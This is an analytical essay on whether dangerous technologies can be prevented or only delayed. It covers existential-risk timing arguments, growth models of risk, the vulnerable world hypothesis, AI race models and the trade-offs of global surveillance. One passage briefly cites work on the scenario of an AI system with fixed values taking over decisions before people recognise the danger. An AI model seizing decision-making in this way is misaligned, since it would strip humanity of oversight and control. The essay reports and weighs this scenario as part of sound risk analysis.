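The history of biological weapons shows how easily an observer can mistake secrecy for restraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992. Someone who judged the treaty in 1978 from public evidence might have concluded that it had worked. Both superpowers already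 knew how to make these weapons, so the treaty could only stop them from keeping and improving their stocks. That kind of restraint depends on governments continuing to comply, and without inspections nobody can be sure that they do.

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in ways that later generations can inherit. Researchers described the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and for years afterwards no other scientist announced such a birth.

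The ban failed to stop one determined scientist, but it kept the practice from spreading. This too is probably only a delay, for the reason Bostrom gives. Researchers are improving the same tools to treat patients who are already alive, and British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for two blood disorders, in 2023. As the tools get better, editing an embryo will take less skill and money.

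Weather weapons may be the closest example of a feasible technology that was prevented from being built. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. Cremer and Kemp report that a 1976 convention against hostile uses of weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. But the convention allows peaceful uses, and several countries still seed clouds to make rain. If someone developed a powerful way to control the weather for farming, it would also be available to armies.

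In all these cases, how long a technology has gone unbuilt is a poor guide to whether people have prevented it or only delayed it. A better guide is whether the barrier holds as the technology gets easier to build. High costs and lack of interest are weak barriers, because progress in neighbouring fields lowers costs and interest can revive. Lasting prevention would need a barrier that strengthens as the tools improve, such as inspections that advance as fast as methods of concealment.

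The motives for restraint matter too, but Maas warns that they are hard to determine. People forget the weapons that nobody built, and they tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He infers that restraint is more common than it looks. That may be right, but some abandoned projects were bad ideas, and a list of successful cases of restraint doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Maas is also cautious about applying this history to AI, which lacks some features that aided restraint in earlier cases, such as a long development period without profitable products.

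### The charge of determinism

Cremer and Kemp accuse Bostrom and like-minded writers of treating technological progress as nearly autonomous, citing the completion conjecture as an example. They also discuss a more sophisticated view, military-economic adaptationism, which holds that competition between states and between firms pushes everyone towards the technologies that give the greatest advantage. In their opinion, both views lead researchers to prepare for dangers they consider inevitable and to pay little attention to bans or to the political and economic causes of risk.

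Historical examples show that competition doesn't always select the best machine. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before they put them to practical use. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners adopted steam because it let them build in towns, where many desperate people needed work.

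These examples are good evidence against strong determinism, but they do not refute the completion conjecture, because people obtained both water power and steam power. The charge fits Bostrom's 2002 claim about commercial technologies better. He supported that claim by arguing that a watertight ban would be extremely difficult. He accepted that imperfect rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but argued that a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines. Nielsen thinks this undervalues partial bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

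Cremer and Kemp are also right that the conjecture is no reason to neglect bans. It concerns what people will obtain if research continues indefinitely, so it is compatible with a ban that works for fifty years. Bostrom relies on this when he answers the futility argument. He argues that even if a technology is certain to arrive, policy can influence when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that all of these matter. His principle of differential technological development starts from this argument.

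*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports the case for delay with an economic model in which a society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is irreversible, so holding back today preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Waiting also has a downside, because people are impatient for the benefits.

Delay can also affect who has a technology. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen does not doubt that others can replicate ASML's advantage, but thinks it might take them well over a decade.

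The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that states struggle to agree on strong rules for a new technology because they are unsure of its effects and only a few of them have it. Agreement gets easier later, but by then industries and institutions have developed around the technology, making it difficult to change course. Rabitz distinguishes this from determinism because the early choices could have gone differently. A delay that only made the same sequence happen later would therefore achieve little. A delay is more useful if people learn about the dangers or build defences before the technology becomes widespread.

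## Whether the path to maturity matters more than the speed

Delay has a cost too, because people wait longer for whatever good a technology would bring. Bostrom and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argue that over the long run this cost is tiny compared with the cost of a worse outcome. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Technological capability has a ceiling.
2. The time after a civilisation reaches the ceiling could be vastly longer than the time before.
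3. Having mature technology does not settle what a civilisation does with it.
4. Nobody can undo some of the choices that people make early on.

If all four are true, arriving sooner adds a little time to a very long period, while better odds of a good outcome improve the prospects for the whole period.

### Progress that runs out

In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) argues that speeding up progress now will not improve the lives of distant generations. He argues that material progress must stop long before human society does, and that those generations will live in a "saturated" world where further progress makes little difference. For the near future, he accepts the common argument that contributing to progress seems very valuable because technological, economic and social progress have greatly improved people's lives.

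The forum introduction *Differential technological development* includes his main example. Suppose magic had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People over the next hundred years would have had much better lives, but after that the same things would have happened, just a century earlier.

The total gain depends on what ends history. If history ends on a fixed date, the magic replaces a hundred years of early life with a hundred years of late life. If it ends when a civilisation runs out of fuel, starting early also brings the end forward, and the gain is smaller still.

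Arithmetic supports the idea that growth must stop. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁸⁶ times as large. The Milky Way has roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁸ economies the size of today's. The writer Jason Crawford argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that people will keep discovering new areas of innovation as old ones slow down. He could be right about the next few centuries and Christiano's argument would be unaffected, because it only requires progress to run out early in a very long future.

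The argument depends on the ceiling. The forum post *assumptions about the far future and cause priority* shows this by comparing two views. On the first, value grows exponentially forever. At 1% a year, a one-year head start would make every later moment 1% better, so speeding up growth could easily be worth more than a small reduction in existential risk. On the second, people soon discover every useful technology and can then add value only by settling space. Because they cannot travel faster than light, value grows no faster than the cube of time. A one-year head start would then make the world only about three millionths better after a million years, and the advantage would keep shrinking.

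### The price of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like a powerful case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom uses an estimate that advanced computers could perform 10⁴² operations a second with the energy of one star, and assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If people could live as simulated minds, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them at once. Each century of delay in settling it would therefore mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for every second. If only biological humans could live there, with ten billion around an average star, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

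These figures rest on the same assumptions as Bostrom's calculation for lives on Earth, and also assume that the extra lives would be worth living. He thinks weaker assumptions would be enough. But he rejects the conclusion that people should hurry, because a catastrophe would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only some.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would remove 1% of its value, and one percentage point of existential risk would remove the same amount in expectation. The expected value is p × (T − d), where p is the chance of a good outcome, T is the length of the future and d is the delay. Raising p from 80% to 81% would be worth a delay of about 12 million years. Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

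By the same calculation, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of the future, so it is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure such a small change, so in practice the lost time hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether a delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

In 2013, Bostrom gave larger estimates of the stakes, covering the whole reachable universe. He arrived at 10³⁴ years of biological human life by assuming, among other things, that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. He admitted that such numbers are debatable. His estimate rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience if minds run on computers. That figure relies on futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate of how much computing a star could power, using technology that nobody has built.

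The second estimate is 10²⁰ times the first, but the difference does not affect the choice between speed and safety, because a larger future increases the losses from delay and catastrophe in the same proportion. The size of the future does matter when people compare existential risk with other problems, such as poverty. Bostrom acknowledges that these comparisons raise unsolved difficulties with infinite values and very small probabilities.

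According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase to mean the loss from expanding into space late, but people now usually use it to mean the loss from failing to expand at all.

### Technology, coordination and insight

If the odds matter so much more than the date, people need to know what improves the odds. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom describes development along three axes: technology, coordination, and insight into how people can use their capabilities. Progress on one can be harmful while the others lag behind.

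In the earlier example of an invention that lets many people cause mass destruction, technology gets ahead of the other two. Bostrom later developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nuclear weapons might have been such an invention, but they require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and expensive to make.

Coordination can also come too early, if it produces a world government that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any one wish for its future. Even if everyone meant well and agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that looked best but was in fact terrible. He therefore also wants people to reach maturity without corrupting their values on the way.

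The shortest route to maturity may therefore not be the safest, but standing still may not be safe either. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for a long time or drift in space for a very long time, but it cannot stay in midair. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it will stay up a little longer and then crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom therefore recommends looking for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state.

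This analogy gives some reason to favor speed if humanity's present condition, like that of a rocket in midair, is too dangerous to last. It offers little help with choosing a path. Engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but Bostrom says no one has solved the corresponding problem for humanity.

### How growth could make the world safer

The best case for speed is that long-term survival matters most and faster growth makes it more likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a model of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell.

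In the simplest model, each level of technology has a hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe at that level. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Suppose humanity must spend 100 years passing through a dangerous stretch of technology, with a hazard of 0.2% a year, and is safe afterwards. The cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stretch takes 50 years, the cumulative risk falls to 0.1 and the chance of survival rises to 90%.

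Stopping is the worst policy in this version. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

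All this assumes that the danger eventually ends. If it never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The full model gives an economic reason why it might fall, using two equations:

C = A × x

hazard = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with their technology, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning risky products. C is actual consumption, and k is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. A planner chooses x at each moment to best balance consumption and safety. The other important parameters are as follows.

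| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| g | How fast technology grows | 2% a year |
| α | How strongly better technology raises the hazard | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard | 2 |
| γ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |
| ρ | How much less the planner values later years | 2% a year |

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the planner gives up none of it for safety, so the hazard rises along with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less and they have more to lose by dying. Eventually the planner starts to trade some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets's suggestion that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Growth shortens the dangerous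 period and makes people willing to pay for safety sooner.

Survival is possible only if two conditions hold. First, β must be greater than α, so that people who kept their consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. Second, γ must be greater than 1, which means that well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption rises. Otherwise, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard never falls fast enough. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and faster growth can make it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence from economics that γ is above 1.

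They point out that this condition also limits the direct benefits of growth. When γ is above 1, faster growth mostly benefits people in the near future, while the loss from a catastrophe lasts forever. Their case for speed therefore includes a version of Christiano's saturation.

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It puts the hazard at about 0.1% a year today, peaking in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on at 65%. An instant ten-year advance in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

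By Bostrom's calculation, with a future of a billion years, that improvement is worth about 11 million years of delay, while the leap brings the future only ten years closer. Nearly all of the long-term value of speed in this model therefore comes from better odds rather than from arriving sooner. The model supports the view that the odds matter more than the date, and conflicts only with the assumption that going slower improves the odds.

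Safety work could also improve survival without faster growth. In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant suggests flattening the curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth stays the same. In the simulation, lowering the hazard by less than 3% at every date would improve survival as much as advancing the whole world's technology by ten years.

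### When faster growth raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe several conditions that would weaken or reverse their result. One is that safety measures might improve at their own pace, however fast technology grows. In their example, the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x depends only on time, falling as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties and legislatures may well work like this, since faster research does not make governments negotiate correspondingly faster.

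The model so far covers background risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing something new. If it is the only kind of risk, stopping development completely is the safest choice. If development continues, the effect of speed depends on whether hurrying makes each step more dangerous. The economist Charles Jones has compared new technologies to rounds of Russian roulette, where playing faster does not change the total risk. But if risky experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, faster development raises the total risk, unless people respond with more safety measures.

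Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If the planner does not respond to the danger, faster development raises the total risk when ζ is above 1. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, faster development raises it only when ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. The threshold rises because the planner responds to extra danger with extra caution, and because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs. In the simulation, the planner will not begin to make sacrifices for about another 25 years, so the threshold of 1 would apply today.

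A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), describes the risk-minimising growth rate as typically positive and possibly high. *Strategy* (2026), an essay in the business newsletter 2PM, goes too far in concluding from this paper that slowing down in response to danger is "structurally misguided". According to the passages it quotes, faster growth can increase transition risk, and there is a limit to the safest rate when hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also wrote in 2024 that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer in the model largely by bringing strict regulation forward.

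The planner may be the weakest part of the model. It gives up more and more consumption for safety as the world gets richer. With the simulation's values, consumption as a share of what is possible eventually halves about every 58 years. Some evidence suggests that rich societies buy more safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites work by Hall and Jones on why societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer. But people who pay for health care get most of the benefit themselves, whereas existential safety is a public good, and rich countries can leave others to pay for it.

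In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption. If so, growth would give rivals more to spend on weapons without making them more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that the safety spending never happens because an AI system with fixed values takes over decisions before people recognise that consumption increases the risk.

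The result applies only when all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. The model therefore gives little support to speeding up one dangerous technology on its own.

### How well the premises hold up

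Even if capability has a ceiling, the future beyond it might be short, or people might have little reason to care about most of it. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last only about another thousand years. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the common belief that the present is uniquely dangerous and that safety will follow, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted this belief without a strong defence.

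Discounting has the same effect. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting, but a constant yearly rate soon makes the distant future almost worthless. The philosopher James Lenman argues that it hardly matters when humanity goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon. Others care mainly about people now alive, which can be a reason for speed.

The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, assuming that success is otherwise nearly certain and that a good future has the same value each year from the date it begins.

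| View of the future | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years and every year counts equally | 10 million years |
| It lasts ten thousand years and every year counts equally | 100 years |
| It lasts indefinitely, but each year counts 0.1% less than the one before or carries a 0.1% risk of ending it | About 10 years |
| The same, at 1% a year | About 1 year |

On the first two views, safety matters more than speed for nearly any delay people would consider. On the last view, a five-year pause would have to reduce risk by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. The path can still matter more than the speed on that view, but whether it does depends on how much each year of waiting reduces risk.

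The claim that technology does not determine how it is used is easier to support. East and West Germany started in 1949 with the same industrial tradition, and by 1989 they were very different societies. That difference looked permanent, but Germany reunited in 1990, which is a reason for caution about calling any outcome irreversible. Many bad arrangements in history have ended in this way, often because people could see a better one next door or move there. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no such neighbour, so permanent failure is plausible, though not proven. Extinction is the only clear case of an irreversible loss, so the argument is strongest where it concerns survival.

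Governance may depend on technology, in which case the three axes are not independent. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By then, scientists had measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica, and manufacturers were working on substitutes. Without the measuring instruments and the substitutes, an agreement would have been much harder to reach. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that better surveillance would make it easier for states to control dangerous groups, and in 2026 that a superintelligence could help people to coordinate and avoid wars. Slowing all technology could therefore slow governance as well. But only some technologies help people to govern, so this is a better argument for developing those technologies than for speeding up technology in general.

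Competition may also leave people with little choice about the path. As the earlier example of ten countries showed, each can gain by building a technology that harms them all. A government that accepted every premise might still hurry because it expected its rivals to. The premises could still be true, because the odds of reaching maturity safely could matter far more than the date even if no one could improve them. But competition does limit who can act on them. A single firm or state that slows down may only change who gets there first, while several acting together could change how dangerous the path is for everyone.

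## Governing technologies that put destruction within easy reach

Rivals most need to cooperate when an invention makes mass destruction easy or advantageous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

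Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody yet knew that a bomb would need scarce materials. Bostrom imagines that one needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. After the first explosions, the police might confiscate glass and batteries, but they would never find every piece. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities.

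The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from some such events, so the threshold is lower than for an existential catastrophe. The default condition has three parts:

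- Preventive policing is weak. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Global governance is weak. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

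Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
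| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" |

Whether easily made weapons would devastate civilisation depends on how much damage each one does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a team could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team in the world would need to succeed.

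In the first-strike example, only large states have the weapons, and the danger comes from their incentives. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through relatively unharmed. Each side would then have had a reason to strike first, fearing that the other was about to.

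If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the same emissions might have meant 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C, and people would still have had ordinary reasons to burn fuel.

Technology can also cause destruction by accident, even when no one acts selfishly. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation about lithium rather than the one about the atmosphere.

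### The chance of drawing a black ball

Suppose every invention has the same small chance p of being a black ball, and that the draws are independent, so the colour of one ball has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one black ball in n draws is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing a black ball, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 draws is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of drawing at least one. After 10,000 draws, the chance of having drawn at least one is above 99.99%. If the chance per draw never falls, a black ball becomes almost certain as long as people keep inventing.

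The total risk depends heavily on p, the chance that any one draw is a black ball, and nobody knows p. At 0.01%, a thousand draws carry a risk of just under 10%. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the website LessWrong, defends free inquiry against Bostrom's remedies and puts the ratio of black balls to white ones at no more than about one in 500 million. At that rate, a thousand draws would carry a risk of only 0.0002%. But the lack of black balls so far is weaker evidence than this estimate implies. Most past inventions are a poor sample because they were much less powerful than the ones people are working on now. The record also can't include a black ball that caused extinction, since nobody would have survived to observe it.

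The assumption that inventions are independent is also doubtful, because inventions come in families that share the same science. Suppose the 1,000 inventions form 100 families of ten, and each family is either entirely black or entirely harmless. If each invention still has a 0.1% chance of being black, the risk of drawing at least one black ball falls from 63% to just under 10%, but drawing one could soon lead to the other nine in its family.

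Earlier inventions can also protect against later ones. If a working defence were already in place for half of the would-be black balls, p would fall to 0.05% and the risk over 1,000 draws to 39%. The LessWrong essay relies on such antidotes to argue for wide and fast progress. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, having more people inventing at once makes the two more likely to arrive together. This effect can be small. If a black ball and its only antidote are among 100 balls in random order, the black ball arrives first 50% of the time when people draw one ball at a time, and about 45% when they draw ten at once. People also have to build and distribute an antidote before it protects anyone.

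The assumption that inventions arrive at random is probably the weakest. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that people usually find dangerous weapons by using a better understanding of nature to direct a search, not by chance. A disastrous arrangement of molecules might never arise naturally, even in billions of years, but a well-informed attacker could search for it. Random drawing therefore understates the danger when people are searching for weapons, and overstates it when researchers can recognise a dangerous line of work and avoid it. Bostrom allows for this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours.

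In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous damage but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, although maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups, at much lower cost. On this view, p depends partly on what people choose to research and how well they have prepared, so it is not a fixed fact about the universe.

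### Why competitors take too little care

Competition can lead developers to neglect safety even if they all know that a technology is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

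A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, teams do not mind who wins. If e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice, all n teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

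s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no chance of disaster. By trying to get ahead, the teams reduce their expected payoffs from 0.5 to 0.25.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ = 1, depending on what the teams know about capabilities.

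| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other and when μ is higher, meaning that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, it is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to skimp on precautions.

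In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. In the model, a race in which everyone's capability is public is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

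*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states learning about a technology over time, with three levels of knowledge and a chance to advance in each period. A state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the middle level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a greater risk of disaster. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1, with e between 0 and 1.

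In equilibrium, each state weighs the danger of acting now against the danger that its rival will act first. More enmity never makes the race safer, but a closer race can raise or lower the risk. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning with what it knows, and the risk then rises when it catches up. It gambles if enmity is high and its less advanced technology might still win. In that case, the risk falls when it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

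Making the technology safer can backfire. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. If the chance is above about 20%, then in the safest equilibrium neither state acts while one of them is ahead, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. Reducing the chance from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore tempt both states to use the most powerful version, making a disaster more likely overall. A much larger reduction would make the race safer again. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation.

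Both models assume that nobody thinks losing is worse than a disaster. A government that did think so would take even greater risks. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible case of his first-strike type of vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival go first.

### Policing and global governance

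Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as a way to make a vulnerable world safe, because it would be almost impossible to achieve and would itself amount to permanent stagnation. He favours slowing the most dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but does not think this is enough where destruction stays easier than defence.

Changing people's motives would not help much against weapons that are easy to obtain. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such weapons to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person, a thousand or a million, so he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of a tenfold range, which is 5–10% of the total if the possibilities span three to six such ranges. Motives matter more when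 only a few states have the weapon, since a friendlier attitude in one or two governments could prevent a war.

To strengthen preventive policing, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

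Domestic surveillance does not stop a government from starting a war, and may make it better at fighting one. To address this risk, Bostrom turns to global governance strong enough to forbid all states to use a devastating technology and to inspect them for compliance. It would also have to compel reluctant states to monitor their own citizens, because one unmonitored laboratory could endanger everyone. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could do this just as well as a world government.

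He also argues that people may have to build such systems before they know they need them. A blogger could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction with no warning, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to set up. One option is to build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He therefore offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but leaves open whether they would be desirable overall. To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and letting officials see only the information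 they need. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic.

Bostrom sets a low threshold for devastation, which makes it harder to justify risking tyranny to prevent it. If a disaster killed 15% of humanity, the survivors could probably rebuild. A worldwide tyranny might be permanent, and Bostrom's own theory gives priority to avoiding permanent losses. By that standard, a 1% risk of permanent tyranny is worth accepting only if the system reduces the risk of extinction, or of an equally permanent disaster, by at least one percentage point.

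The LessWrong essay questions whether a global surveillance state would reduce the risk at all. States caused most of the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. For example, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A government charged with preventing every dangerous invention would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back any technology that might strengthen its opponents, and develop powerful weapons for itself. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it, and many states still subsidise fossil fuels.

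This is good evidence against assuming that a world state would be benevolent, but weaker evidence against limited measures. The essay concedes that modest international controls on nuclear weapons and other especially risky technologies could help.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom would wait for dangerous technologies to appear and then police their use. He would rather direct research from the start, using a map of possible technologies that shows how they depend on one another and where the dangers lie. The map need not be complete, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part. Ćirković overstates the contrast, since Bostrom also wants to steer research. A map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to develop one, and somebody would still have to stop people from exploring the forbidden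 areas. Mapping could reduce the amount of policing needed, but probably could not replace it.

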